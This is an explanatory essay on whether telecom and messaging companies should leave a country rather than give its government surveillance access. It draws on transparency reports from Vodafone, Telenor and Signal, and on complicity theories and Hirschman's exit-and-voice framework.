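# Should companies leave a country rather than give its government surveillance access?

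## What governments demand and how companies can respond

Governments almost everywhere have legal powers to obtain information about people from the companies that carry their calls, deliver their messages and store their files. Police use these powers to find a kidnapper's phone or build a case against a fraudster, and intelligence agencies use them against spies and terrorists. Some governments also use them against journalists, protesters and political opponents. A company that receives an order can obey it, fight it as far as the law allows, or stop some or all of its business in the country. Phone operators, VPN providers and Apple have all withdrawn fully or partly from countries in recent years.

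An access demand is an order or legal requirement that a company give its users' data, or the ability to obtain it, to a government. A demand may cover one person for one week, or everybody on a network for as long as the network exists. With network-wide access, the company may never learn whose calls officials listened to. The case for leaving a country depends a good deal on which kind of demand the company faces.

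### From one person's records to the design of the system

The narrowest demand is for data a company already stores about a particular person. In the United States, the type of order required depends on how sensitive the data is, according to Meta's *Information for law enforcement authorities*. With a subpoena (a formal demand for records), investigators can get a user's name, length of service and recent IP addresses, which identify internet connections. With a court order, they can also get message headers. To see stored messages and photos, they need a search warrant, which requires probable cause. The order must name an account and a type of record, so the company can check it, and Meta will not process a request that is vague or too broad.

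Orders of this kind can still add up to a great deal of surveillance. The Norwegian phone group Telenor reported in its *Annual Authority Request Disclosure Report 2025* (2025) that it received 3,697,888 requests for historical data in a single year in Bangladesh, where it has about 84 million subscribers. It met 99.998 percent of them. One request can cover several people, and several requests can concern the same person, so the figure doesn't show how many people were affected.

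A retention mandate goes further, because it requires a company to keep records on all its users for a set time, before anyone suspects them of anything. *Tech Exodus*, by the Canadian law professor Michael Geist, contrasts this with the American rule, under which the government can make a provider preserve existing records for 90 days, with one extension, while it seeks a court order. The United States has no federal retention mandate, and the European Union's highest court struck down general retention regimes in 2014 and 2016. India, by contrast, ordered VPN providers in 2022 to keep customer information for five years. These providers hide a user's internet address by passing traffic through their own servers, and many promise customers that they keep no logs, so complying would mean changing the product they sell.

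Lawful interception lets authorities receive communications as they happen. Vodafone's *Law Enforcement Disclosure report* (2014) describes how this works in most of the British phone group's markets. The operator builds the capability into its network and keeps control of it. When it receives a valid order, it sends the target's calls, texts and associated data to the agency's monitoring centre. Vodafone prefers European technical standards that put a formal handover point between the operator and the agency, so that the agency cannot move freely through the network. Agencies ask for live content far less often than for records. In the Czech Republic in 2022, for example, Vodafone received 6,199 interception demands and 306,742 demands for communications data, according to its *Government assistance demands reporting* (2023).

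### Direct access

Some governments have arrangements that let officials take data from a network without asking the provider or even telling it. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, civil society groups, investors and academics, calls this "direct access". Its *Defining Direct Access* (2021) lists several forms. A law can require an operator to give officials access to its facilities and software, route traffic through a government installation, or install equipment that copies whole streams of data. Direct access usually takes data in bulk, whereas ordinary requests tend to have a target.

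Vodafone's 2014 report brought direct government access to phone networks to wide attention, a year after Edward Snowden exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. It covered government demands in 29 countries over the twelve months to March 2014. In "a small number of countries", Vodafone wrote, the law gave agencies a permanent link into the network that bypassed the operator's control over interception. It reported similar links to stored communications data. The company did not name the countries, reportedly for fear of retaliation against staff. The Guardian put the number at "about six", and the Institute for Human Rights and Business repeated that figure in *Vodafone’s Transparency Report*. Vodafone's privacy officer, Stephen Deadman, told the newspaper that "these pipes exist", as quoted in the Centre for Internet and Society's *Vodafone Report Explains Government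 Access to Customer Data*. He called for an end to direct access, arguing that without a warrant nobody outside can see what is happening.

Later disclosures are patchy. Vodafone has continued to publish country figures, and the newest in its archive, on its page *What are law enforcement agencies?*, cover 2023-24. It did not mention direct access in its figures for 2021 and 2022, and it could not lawfully publish any numbers for Egypt, Romania or Turkey. Telenor was more explicit in its 2025 report, stating that the law in some countries obliges it to allow "permanent direct access" without controlling or seeing what the authorities intercept. It did not name those countries, though it had mobile operations in only six that year. Direct access has therefore continued after the publicity of 2014, but the public record does not show how widespread it is.

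Direct access also makes transparency reports less informative. Where agencies have their own link to the network, Vodafone receives no demands to count, so a low number in a transparency report can mean that surveillance is either limited or extensive. Operators also lose the option of rejecting faulty warrants, because agencies don't have to send them any. They can still lobby for a change in the law or stop operating the network.

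### Orders about where data sits and how encryption works

Other demands concern the way a company builds its service. A government may require it to store data inside the country, where local police and courts can reach the servers. Police who seize a server cannot read encrypted data on it without the keys, the secret values that unscramble it. A company can store these keys separately from the data. Apple uses some data centres that belong to other firms, but its *iCloud data security overview* states that Apple always stores the keys in its own. If the law requires the keys to stay in the country too, the authorities can demand them from whoever holds them there, without asking a court in the company's home country for help.

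The broadest orders require a company to change its encryption. The UK government can issue a technical capability notice, a secret order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requiring a company to be able to give access to data. In February 2025 journalists reported that Apple had received such a notice covering its strongest form of cloud encryption, and Apple withdrew that feature from UK users the same month. The campaign group Privacy International argues in *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* that hackers and other states can also exploit a weakness made for one government. Some laws address this worry by exempting companies from creating a systemic vulnerability, meaning a weakness that endangers users other than the target, but companies and governments disagree about what counts as one.

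### What encryption hides

Suppose a nurse texts a journalist one night to say that a hospital is concealing deaths. The words of the text are content, while the two phone numbers, the time and the nurse's location are metadata. Vodafone compared metadata to the address on an envelope and content to the letter inside. The metadata alone is enough for someone trying to identify the journalist's source.

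When a nurse sends an ordinary text message, the phone operator can read it, and it needs the metadata to deliver the message and calculate the bill. An agency with the right order can get both the message and the metadata. With end-to-end encryption, only the users' devices hold the keys, so the company that runs the app cannot read the messages, even under a court order. It may still hold a lot of metadata. Geist (2024) found, in *Lawful Interception of Communication by Security and Intelligence Organizations*, that WhatsApp cannot produce message content but can disclose a user's contact list and group information. Once WhatsApp has approved a legal request, it also records whom that user contacts, when, and from which IP address. These records may still put the nurse at risk, even though the content of her messages is protected.

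Signal, a non-profit messaging app, also tries to hold almost no metadata. In a case that Signal (2026) made public in March, a US grand jury asked for information on 37 phone numbers. Seven had no account, and for 24 more Signal had nothing from the period in question. For the other six, it supplied what the subpoena asked for, which was when each account was created and when it last connected. Neither fact would reveal that the nurse had written to a journalist. Signal's *Government Requests*, updated in November 2026, lists a second, later subpoena from the same court.

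The phrase "end-to-end encrypted" can mislead when a service has several parts. By default, Apple encrypts everything in iCloud, its online storage service, but keeps most of the keys, so it can unlock a customer's photos or notes. Only 15 categories of data, such as passwords and health records, are end-to-end encrypted. An optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, raises the number to 25. Messages are among the 15, but if the customer backs up the phone to iCloud under the default setting, the backup contains a copy of the key to the messages, and Apple holds the key to the backup. That helps to explain why an FBI chart of nine messaging apps, described in Just Security's *We Now Know What Information the FBI Can Obtain*, listed Apple's iMessage among three that could yield limited message content. Even with the optional setting on, Apple can see file sizes, dates and device serial numbers.

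### Secrecy and local staff

Many of these laws forbid companies to discuss the demands they receive. In Vodafone's local businesses, a few employees with security clearance handle the demands, and Vodafone wrote that the law bars them from discussing a demand with their managers. In some countries they may not even reveal that the technical systems exist. Agencies do not tell these employees what an investigation is about. A chief executive may therefore have to decide whether to stay in a country without knowing what the company's staff there do for the security services. A company that leaves in protest may also be unable to say publicly what it objects to. The American subpoena to Signal came with a one-year ban on mentioning it, which a court loosened only after the American Civil Liberties Union took up the matter. UK law bars Apple from discussing any notice, and the government will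 neither confirm nor deny that one exists.

Local employees give a government leverage over a company that fines do not. Vodafone warned that its staff could face prison if it refused lawful demands, and Telenor, defending its conduct in Myanmar, has argued that an employer cannot give instructions that put employees' lives at direct risk. Phone companies need local staff to run a network. Internet companies often do not, so some governments have passed laws requiring them to have local staff. India's Information Technology Rules of 2021, for example, require large social media companies to appoint a compliance officer who lives in the country and can be held personally liable if the company fails in its duties. Such a rule means that later access demands go to someone the police can arrest, even if it looks like ordinary administration.

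Samantha Ndiwalana does not accept the danger to staff as a full explanation. In *Telcos hang up on multistakeholder accountability to facilitate government demands*, she grants that operators are unusually exposed to pressure but argues that this does not explain why they disclose so little about who issued an order and how they handled it. In 2022, four of the operators assessed by her organisation, Ranking Digital Rights, belonged to the Global Network Initiative. Vodafone and the South African group MTN are no longer active members, which leaves Orange and Telenor.

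### What a company can do

The simplest response is to comply, and most companies do so with most orders. "Refusal to comply with a country's laws is not an option," Vodafone wrote in 2014, because a government can withdraw an operator's licence. Its position has changed little since. In its *Annual Report 2026* (2026), Vodafone accepts that lawful orders may still breach human rights and promises to challenge those that are too broad.

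Companies can contest an order in court, but more often they send back a defective document or interpret a request narrowly. Telenor tells its local teams to interpret requests as narrowly as they can, and to hold back where the legal basis is unclear or the human rights risk is serious, so far as they can do so without "disproportionate reprisals". That exception matters most in the countries where refusal is most needed. A company with no local office has more room to resist. It can insist that foreign police use a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one state asks another to obtain evidence for it. The request then has to satisfy the law of the company's home country.

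A company can limit what it could be forced to hand over by holding less data before any order arrives. Signal keeps very little, but a phone operator cannot do the same, since it has to know which mast a phone is near to connect a call. The law often treats the two differently as well. The American interception statute of 1994 requires phone carriers to maintain the ability to intercept communications but, as Geist notes, excludes electronic messaging services. If a retention mandate covers apps, they can't avoid holding the data it specifies either.

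Partial withdrawal means removing something from a country while still serving people there. A company can remove a feature, as Apple did in the United Kingdom, servers, as several VPN firms did in India, or staff. Proton, a Swiss email and VPN company, began moving infrastructure to Germany when Switzerland proposed wider surveillance rules, though the Swiss government then paused the proposal. Taking servers out of a country can put data beyond the reach of its police while the service continues much as before. Removing a security feature leaves users there with weaker protection, even though the company has refused to weaken security for everyone else. Withdrawing staff protects them and makes it easier for the company to refuse later demands.

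Full withdrawal means ending the service for everyone in the country. An app company with no local office can do this from abroad and lose little besides its users, who may switch to another app the same day. It can also refuse an order and let the government block the app. A mobile operator has a licence, thousands of masts and a payroll, and switching off its network would cut people off from their families and emergency services. Operators therefore tend to leave by selling, as Telenor did in Myanmar. The buyer takes over the masts and customer records and faces the same government demands. A sale is not necessarily a protest. Telenor describes the sale of its Pakistani business, completed in 2025, as a step towards a simpler and less risky group.

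People hold roughly three positions on what companies should do. Some think a company should withdraw, at least in part, when staying would mean taking part in abuses it cannot prevent. Others think it should stay and limit the harm, because users are usually better off with a company that narrows government orders and protects what it can than with whatever would replace it. A third group thinks governments and courts should decide how much access the state needs, and that a company doing business in a country should carry out that country's lawful orders.

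## The case for leaving

The messaging app Signal says it will leave a country rather than weaken its encryption. In February 2023, when the British parliament was debating an online safety bill, Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, said it would "absolutely 100% walk" if forced to choose, according to IAPP's *Messaging app will leave UK if law weakens end-to-end encryption* (2023). Later that year Whittaker extended the policy to any jurisdiction, as the security writer Schneier (2023) noted in *Signal Will Leave the UK Rather Than Add a Backdoor*. Signal has since repeated the warning over a European Union proposal and, as Global News reported, before a Canadian parliamentary committee. It has not had to act on these warnings. In Canada, Geist (2026), in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 282*, describes a growing number of companies that say they too would leave or withdraw services.

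Whittaker gave the fullest account of the reasons for leaving in Signal's *For a future with privacy, not mass surveillance* (2025), an open letter to Germany about the EU proposal to require scanning of every message on people's devices. All Signal's users share one network, so a weakness made for Europe would be "a vector into every other part". Some people elsewhere depend on private messages for their lives, and Signal will not put them at risk to keep a market. Whittaker also wrote that Signal provides only private communication and that the proposal threatened its existence.

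People who favour withdrawal worry that giving a government access would make a company complicit in wrongful surveillance, break a promise to its users, and lead other governments to ask for the same access. Some also hold that a company should not do certain things even if another company would do them. These arguments apply to different government demands, and a company can accept one argument without accepting the others.

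### Complicity

According to the complicity argument, a government will use surveillance access to commit serious wrongs, such as jailing people for what they say. The company knows this, or would know if it looked, and helps by providing the access. Nobody should knowingly help with a serious wrong, so a company that cannot stay without helping should leave.

A company may argue that its help makes no difference because officials would get the same information some other way. The philosopher Christopher Kutz's theory of complicity answers this kind of argument. One of his main examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* recounts that about 1,000 aircraft started a firestorm that killed tens of thousands of civilians, and that 999 would have killed just as many. Each airman could truthfully say that he had changed nothing, so if people were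 responsible only for the difference they make, none of the airmen would be responsible for the deaths.

In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) holds people accountable for a wrong when they intentionally take part in it, "independently of the actual difference I make". He adds that the form of accountability depends on a person's position, so someone who took part in a group's act is accountable in a different way from someone who did the harm directly. Levine doesn't think anyone should accuse the individual airmen of homicide, but he thinks they owe regret and self-scrutiny that a person at home in Iowa does not.

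A company under orders will say that it never intended anyone's arrest. Kutz has an example for this too, which Pauer-Studer describes in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. He may have doubts about the company's aims, but he keeps working with it, and for Kutz that is enough to make him complicit. Pauer-Studer thinks this relies too much on psychology, since some people can persuade themselves that they only do their own small job. She would ask whether their account of the job is coherent, given what the organisation does. Lawson (2013) changes Kutz's view more simply, by blaming people who knowingly take part. This would apply to a phone operator that dislikes what the police do with its interception equipment but maintains the equipment anyway.

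Kutz explains why a company may have to answer for surveillance, but a board deciding whether to leave also has to judge how serious the company's part is. Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a way to do this in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). In *On complicity and compromise: a précis* (2017), they define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. They treat it as a matter of degree. Blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for helping, how much the help contributes, and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes the formula as:

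blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Someone with no responsibility gets no blame, however bad the result. Someone who hates the wrongdoer's purpose can still get a lot.

### Hidden access to a messaging app

Suppose a government that jails journalists' sources secretly orders an end-to-end encrypted messaging service to let officials read the messages of any account they choose. The service can comply without breaking its encryption. Matthew Hatfield of the campaign group OpenMedia told Canadian MPs that a provider can build in access before the app encrypts a message, or while the message is briefly unencrypted (House of Commons, *Evidence*, 2026). So the service writes an update that copies messages on the sender's phone and sends the copies to officials. A nurse who writes to a journalist about concealed deaths still sees a notice that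 her messages are end-to-end encrypted.

The wrong is grave because officials identify the nurse and jail her for telling the truth. Lepora and Goodin judge how bad a wrong is separately from the character of the person who commits it, so this one is just as grave if the officer who reads her messages sincerely believes he is protecting the state.

Responsibility depends on whether the service knows that it is contributing, whether it knows that the result is wrong, and whether it acts voluntarily. The service knows that it is contributing because its own engineers write the update. It may not know whom officials are watching, but Lepora and Goodin also count what a contributor could and should have found out. The service can easily learn that this government jails journalists' sources. Similarly, a phone operator that gives officials direct access to its network may not know whose calls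 they hear, but that is a poor excuse if it knows what they do to people they dislike.

Voluntariness is harder to judge. Reagle's example of duress is a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint and so deserves no blame. An employee whom the police can arrest is in a similar position. The head office is not, as long as it can get its staff to safety and close the service, because having the option to leave helps make staying voluntary.

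The service's contribution to the nurse's arrest is large. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution essential if the wrong could not have happened without it in any similar situation. The service's contribution is essential in this sense because officials cannot read messages through the app unless the service changes it. The service is one step removed from the arrest, since an official still has to pick the nurse's account. Withdrawing the update later would not undo the arrest.

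Unlike a willing supplier, the service does not share the government's purpose. Reagle describes consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that a regime can track innocent people. Because they have made the regime's plan their own, he classes them as joint wrongdoers, which is worse than being complicit.

Some invented numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1, illustrate the formula. If badness is 0.9, responsibility 0.8, contribution 0.9 and shared purpose 0, blame is about 0.65. If the police hold the service's staff and responsibility falls to 0.2, blame falls to about 0.16. Nobody can measure these factors to one decimal place, so the formula is more useful as a list of what to argue about. In this case the service could argue that it acted under duress, but it would struggle to dispute the other factors.

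### If a worse company takes over

One objection is that if the service leaves, the nurse will use another app, perhaps one whose provider keeps more records and challenges fewer government orders. People who raise this objection may mean that leaving achieves nothing, or that it makes things worse.

Kutz responds to the claim that leaving achieves nothing as he does to the airmen. He holds that a company is accountable for what it takes part in, whether or not another company would have stepped in. The legal philosopher John Gardner disagrees. He thinks accomplices make a difference through what the main wrongdoer does, which implies that a company whose help really changes nothing is not an accomplice. Lepora and Goodin take a middle position. They count a contribution as potentially essential if the wrong depends on it along some possible paths, as when a second assassin fires only if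 the first one misses. A replaceable company therefore bears less blame, but still some. Cutting contribution to 0.3 in the example above lowers blame to about 0.22.

How replaceable a company is depends on what the government wants from it. If a phone operator leaves, another can run the same masts and interception equipment, but only a messaging service can send an update to the phones of people who already trust its app. If the service leaves, its users know they have switched apps and can be more careful about what they write. They lose that chance if it secretly gives the government access, so a trusted company that has done this may be more dangerous to them than one with a bad reputation.

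The claim that leaving makes things worse is harder to answer, and Lepora and Goodin don't offer a general answer. Their book begins with a young soldier in a war-torn country who asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when committing rape. Lepora said yes. They conclude that complicity of this kind "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation", a passage quoted in the review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, but they would still call the lesser evil an evil. Complicity therefore gives a company a reason to leave, sometimes a very strong one, which it has to weigh against what leaving does to its users.

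This argument covers any demand that serves abuse, however narrow. An order for one dissident's address can do as much harm to that person as a permanent link into the network. Direct access and hidden access are the clearest cases, because the company cannot screen out abusive uses. A retention mandate contributes to abuse less directly, since officials usually have to request the records afterwards. The argument is much weaker against a government whose courts mostly confine surveillance to serious crime. Signal has directed its warnings at the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada, and its case against those governments relies more on the other arguments.

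### The promise to users

One argument for leaving is that a company should keep its promises to users. Whittaker said in 2023 that Signal had never weakened its privacy promises, and its vice-president Udbhav Tiwari used nearly the same words about Canada in May 2026, as Geist recorded. People who were told that nobody else could read their messages wrote things they would otherwise have kept to themselves. If the company now secretly lets officials read those messages, it deceives those people, even if the officials are honest and have a warrant.

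American consumer law contains a version of this argument. In an August 2025 letter, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, warned Apple, Signal and other technology companies that promising encryption and then weakening security for a foreign government could be a deceptive practice. The letter was only a warning and concerned American consumers, but it means that a secret concession to one government may be unlawful in another country.

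A company can avoid breaking its promise of privacy by changing its terms openly. It can announce in advance that it will no longer guarantee privacy in a certain country, and people can then decide whether to stay. Apple did something similar when it withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users instead of secretly weakening it. An open change breaks no promise, although it leaves users less protected, so the promise argument alone supports partial withdrawal at most.

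Secrecy laws limit a company's ability to warn users, but a company that may not mention an order may still be able to withdraw a guarantee without giving a reason. An announcement does little to protect messages people have already sent if the order covers those too. It may also not reach people abroad who write to users in the affected country and have never read the company's terms. If the law forces a company to keep displaying a guarantee that has become false, the company can stay honest only by ending the service.

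The promise argument covers hidden access, secret changes to encryption, and retention mandates for VPN providers that promise to keep no logs. It doesn't depend on how bad the government is. It barely applies to an ordinary phone operator, which never told its customers that the police couldn't listen. This is odd, because a company can escape the argument by promising nothing.

### Precedent

A company that has never built a way to read its users' messages can truthfully tell any government that it can't read them. If it builds one for a government it trusts, other governments, some of them far worse, will find out and demand the same access. The company will no longer be able to say that it can't comply, and will have to explain why it trusts one government and not another. On this argument, it should refuse the first request even from a government it trusts.

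In BetaKit's *Signal VP reminds lawmakers the secure messaging app won't comply* (2026), Tiwari says Signal has refused orders from Russia, China and North Korea. An exception for Canada would make those refusals harder to defend.

Access can also spread to new purposes inside one country. In June 2026 the British government wanted phones and other devices to scan for nudity to protect children. Signal's *Surveillance Is Not Safety* (2026) replied that such powers "never remain narrowly scoped", and that a system built to detect nudity could later look for political speech. Commercial incentives can spread access to other countries, because running one weakened product everywhere is cheaper than running a different one in each country. According to the FTC's letter, quoted in TechRadar's *FTC calls on big tech to resist UK and EU demands* (2025), foreign governments may be counting on companies'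 incentive to simplify.

Hackers can use the access that companies build for governments. Hatfield told Canadian MPs that in 2024 Chinese state hackers got into America's largest phone companies through interception points required by a 1994 US law, and that the breach affected more than a million people. He added that in February 2026 the FBI reported breaches of its own systems through the same kind of access. These breaches are better evidence than most arguments about precedent, because they have already happened.

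The rest is prediction, and "never" is too strong, because the same 1994 law still excludes messaging services more than thirty years later. Governments do copy one another. According to Hatfield, the Canadian minister promised to bring the bill into line with allies' laws such as this one, although Hatfield thinks the bill goes much further. A company that leaves avoids showing that compliance is technically possible, but other parliaments can copy the law whether or not that company has complied.

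The precedent argument is strongest against orders that change how a product works for everyone, such as a technical capability notice or a demand for hidden access in an app. It gives a company a reason to refuse even a government with good courts, where the complicity argument is weaker. The precedent argument is weak against lawful interception on phone networks, because governments have required that for decades and learn nothing new when one more operator complies. A company can avoid building the access by removing the feature, but other governments may notice that an order was enough to get it switched off.

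### Acts a company should not do itself

The integrity argument concerns the company's own conduct more than its effects. Some acts are wrong even if someone else would do them instead. A locksmith is right to refuse to copy a customer's key for a stalker, even if another locksmith would agree to do it. Similarly, a messaging service that secretly passes on what a user writes acts against that user, whatever officials then do with the information.

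Pauer-Studer's discussion of professional roles helps to explain why some companies feel this more than others. She argues that a basketball player can commit a foul and still be a basketball player, but someone who rejects the rules that make up the game is no longer playing it. Signal sees surveillance as that kind of rejection. Tiwari said in October 2026 that complying with the Canadian bill "would fundamentally break Signal". A conglomerate that sells phones, broadband and television has no single purpose that surveillance would destroy. Its engineers may still refuse to write the code, and the integrity argument then applies to them as people, perhaps more convincingly than to a corporation.

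Critics say that a company that leaves to protect its integrity makes its staff feel better while its users lose the safest service they had. This criticism is serious where compliance would weaken a service only a little. In Canada, the government cut the proposed retention period for metadata from a year to six months, and a spokesman for the minister says the law would not require companies to decrypt messages. Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026), in *Signal: We won't comply with Canadian surveillance bill*, points out that any retention would be a large change for Signal, which stores only a phone number and two timestamps for each user. Even so, a Signal that kept six months of metadata and still protected content might serve many Canadians better than the app they would move to. If the law required no more than that, leaving to preserve Signal's integrity could deprive them of a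 better service.

The charge that a company leaves to keep its own hands clean, at the expense of its users, is weaker in Signal's case for two reasons. First, Signal says that a weaker design would put its users outside Canada at risk. If that is right, staying would also come at the expense of users. Second, Tiwari said that Signal has never deliberately cut off a country. It refuses the order and carries on until the government tells internet providers to restrict the app, and he expects the same in Canada. People there would keep the full service until their own government acted. Refusing and carrying on is much harder for a company with local staff and a licence, and the charge is often fair against such a company.

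The integrity argument for leaving applies when the company itself deceives or spies on its users. It applies less when officials use an operator's equipment without the operator's involvement, and very little when the company openly explains a data retention mandate to its customers.

### Court-approved requests for data the company already holds

None of these arguments works well against a narrow, court-approved order for records that a company already has. Signal itself fights such orders but is "sometimes forced to comply", as it wrote of the subpoena it published in March 2026. The later one, issued in October, named four phone numbers. Only one had an account, according to the anoni.net community's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026), and Signal again supplied only the account's creation time and last connection date. Signal's archive of such demands goes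 back to 2016 and includes search warrants from California and a request from Luxembourg under a mutual legal assistance treaty.

If the investigation concerns a kidnapping, the badness factor is zero, and so is any blame for contributing. Signal breaks no promise by complying, because it has told its users for years what it can disclose. It also doesn't change the product, so other governments learn nothing new about what Signal can do. But a grand jury doesn't normally tell a company why it wants the records, so Signal cannot be certain that every case is a kidnapping. It relies on the court to vet the requests, and on having very little data to hand over.

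Whittaker has pointed to a harder case. *Signal president says company will not comply* (Robison, 2023) reports that a mother in Nebraska faced up to two years in prison for giving her daughter abortion pills, and that private messages detectives obtained from Facebook with a search warrant helped the prosecution. The order was narrow and lawful, and Facebook already had the messages. People who think the prosecution was a grave wrong can fairly call Facebook's help complicity, but hardly anyone suggests that Facebook should have left Nebraska over it. Facebook could have kept the messages out of its own reach by introducing end-to-end encryption, without leaving anywhere.

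## The case for staying and limiting the harm

A company can think that a government's surveillance is wrong and still decide that its users are better off if it stays. People who defend this choice want the company to give the government as little access as it can while it keeps serving people who would otherwise have to use something worse.

Suppose a government orders an end-to-end encrypted messaging service to keep its users' metadata for six months, and the most popular local app has no such encryption. If the service complies, the police can learn that a nurse wrote to a journalist. If it leaves and she switches to the local app, they can read her messages. A company that stays can also reject orders that lack a valid warrant, tell users what it now records, publish the number of orders it receives, and collect nothing beyond what the law requires. The local app's operator may not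 do any of these things.

The case for staying depends on what users would turn to if the company left. Someone who can install Signal, which stores almost no data about its users, gains little when another service stays. Phone operators have a stronger case for staying, because no foreign app can replace a mobile network. People under repressive governments may need these services most, but using them is also more dangerous there, and a service that helps dissidents speak may also help the government control them. *Googling Freedom* argues that information services bear a special responsibility to people who are not free, since an exchange that would be harmless elsewhere can lead to years of hard labour.

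In 2006 Human Rights Watch found that Yahoo censored its Chinese search engine about as heavily as Baidu, China's largest search engine, and much more heavily than Google and Microsoft's MSN did. So a company's own choices mattered, at least for censorship, though companies have less choice when a government orders them to hand over one named account.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman explained how leaving and protesting affect each other in his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). *Exit and Voice* (Hirschman, 2018), a dictionary entry on the same ideas, defines exit as withdrawing from a relationship and voice as trying to repair it by complaining or proposing improvements. Hirschman was writing about customers of firms, members of organisations and citizens of states. A company that objects to a government's demand for access is in a similar position, with the government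 in the role of the failing organisation.

Leaving is an unclear way to object. Customers who stop buying a product rarely explain why, and a company that leaves under a secrecy order may not be allowed to. Staying and objecting lets a company tell the government what is wrong, but it takes effort and can bring reprisals. It also has a free-rider problem. A company that fights an order in court pays for the case, while all its competitors benefit if it wins, so each would rather let another do it. This is one reason for companies to act through groups such as the Global Network Initiative.

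A business takes complaints more seriously from an important customer who might leave. Similarly, a government can ignore a company that it knows will never leave. But once the company has left, it can no longer threaten to go, and it has nobody there to object to the next order. Its influence is therefore greatest while it can still leave but hasn't. A company that wants to stay and object should keep the cost of leaving low, for instance by employing few people locally and storing its encryption keys abroad. A phone operator with thousands of masts will find it harder to make a credible threat to leave.

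The government must also have something to lose if a company leaves. Hirschman notes that authoritarian rulers have often gotten rid of their critics by allowing or ordering them to emigrate, and that Castro's Cuba did so on a large scale. A government might likewise welcome the departure of its least cooperative phone company.

Hirschman's best-known example of exit doing harm is a declining public school. The parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, the remaining parents complain less, and the school gets worse. Similarly, if the most careful companies leave a country first, those that remain may not object to the government's next demand for access. Loyalty that isn't blind can slow this decline by keeping people in an organisation long enough to try to improve it.

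Leaving, or being able to leave, can also make complaint or reform more likely. Hirschman suggests that parents who had always felt powerless might start to complain once they had vouchers to spend at another school. Before the First World War, several European states extended the vote while many of their people were emigrating, partly because emigration had made reform look less risky to those in power. His theory therefore doesn't imply that a company should always stay.

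He also distinguishes vertical voice, which is complaining to the authorities, from horizontal voice, which is citizens talking to each other. People usually need to talk to each other before they can organise a complaint, and the harshest regimes suppress both kinds of voice. Phone and messaging companies carry these conversations. If a messaging service leaves, people may lose a place to talk, but if it stays and lets officials read everything, they may no longer talk freely. Staying protects horizontal voice only if the conversations remain private.

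### Google's compromise in China

The most detailed philosophical defence of staying concerns censorship. From 2002, filtering by Chinese internet providers made Google's search engine, which ran on servers abroad, slow and unreliable in China. In 2006 Google opened a censored version, Google.cn, inside the country. The business ethicist George Brenkert, in *Google, Human Rights, and Moral Compromise* (2009), argues that Google did something wrong but may still have been entitled to do it.

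Brenkert argues that the right to information forbids those with power over people to block information they could otherwise get, but doesn't oblige every company to supply it. A search engine that listed only evangelical websites would violate nobody's rights, because people could search elsewhere. But Google left out pages under rules the Chinese government used to keep them from everyone. Brenkert calls this "obedient complicity", which means following a government's laws in ways that support its serious and intentional violations of human rights. He compares it with a business that chose to operate in South Africa and then followed the apartheid rules.

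Brenkert thinks two common defences fail. The first is that the censorship would have been much the same without Google. Under a United Nations document on business and human rights, this would be a reason to say that Google wasn't complicit, but Brenkert thinks the document misapplies the point. The second, from the business ethicist Michael Santoro, is that a company has a human rights duty only if it can influence the government and can bear the losses that follow. Brenkert objects that a company with no influence could then do a wide range of harmful things and disclaim responsibility for them.

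Google was therefore complicit, but it also had duties to its employees, shareholders and users. Brenkert defines a moral compromise as violating one value to protect another when both can't be honoured. A company needs to make one when the facts are uncertain, the decision can't wait, its duties conflict and it is vulnerable. Google had waited about three years, while Baidu's share of the market rose from 2.5 percent in 2003 to 46 percent in 2005 and Google's fell below 30 percent.

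Brenkert then applies four tests:

- **Fairness.** The compromise should not put those who respect the right at a disadvantage, and respecting it should not demand an unreasonable sacrifice. Google's competitors were all filtering, so it gained no unfair advantage over them. On sacrifice, Brenkert borrows Richard De George's view of whistleblowers, who in De George's opinion have no duty to ruin themselves when speaking out is unlikely to prevent the harm.
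- **Harm.** The compromise is harder to justify if it threatens lives, lasts long or adds to what people already suffer. Brenkert thinks that Google added nothing, because the government already blocked the same pages.
- **Integrity.** The company must make the decision openly and with an understanding of what it is giving up.
- **Mitigation.** It must reduce the damage as far as it can.

A company that passes is still guilty of the violation, and its critics are right to keep complaining. Brenkert says Google could also have left, and that it would have had to stop filtering if conditions changed, even if that meant withdrawing.

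The argument applies less well to surveillance. Brenkert compares Google's filter to one more screen in front of a view that other screens already hide. But a company that gives the police a dissident's private messages may be giving them something they could not get elsewhere, and someone may go to prison. Google seems to have seen the difference. Brenkert counts it as a mitigating step that Google offered no email or blogs in China, so that it would hold no personal information for the government to request. His defense of a company that kept its riskiest products out of the country would not have covered Yahoo, which gave Chinese authorities information that they used to convict a journalist.

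### The case against the compromise

The philosophers Gary Dann and Neil Haddow reached the opposite conclusion about Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. They argue that some of these companies violated the human right of Chinese citizens to exchange information freely. They find the companies' justifications, which claim that an act was right in the circumstances, and their excuses, which admit that it was wrong but deny full blame, both insufficient. Obeying unjust laws may be necessary for doing business in China, but in their view that need does not outweigh protecting people's rights. *Google in China* reaches a similar conclusion through natural law, the idea that some rights exist whatever a state's laws provide. It concludes that a responsible company must not help repressive governments censor.

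Although they reach different conclusions, Brenkert agrees with Dann and Haddow that Google did wrong and that Chinese law doesn't excuse it, since Google chose to enter the country. They disagree about how a company violates the right. Dann and Haddow think the companies themselves violate it, but Brenkert thinks a company that filters on its own initiative violates nobody's right as long as people can search elsewhere, and that Google did wrong only by taking part in a government's scheme.

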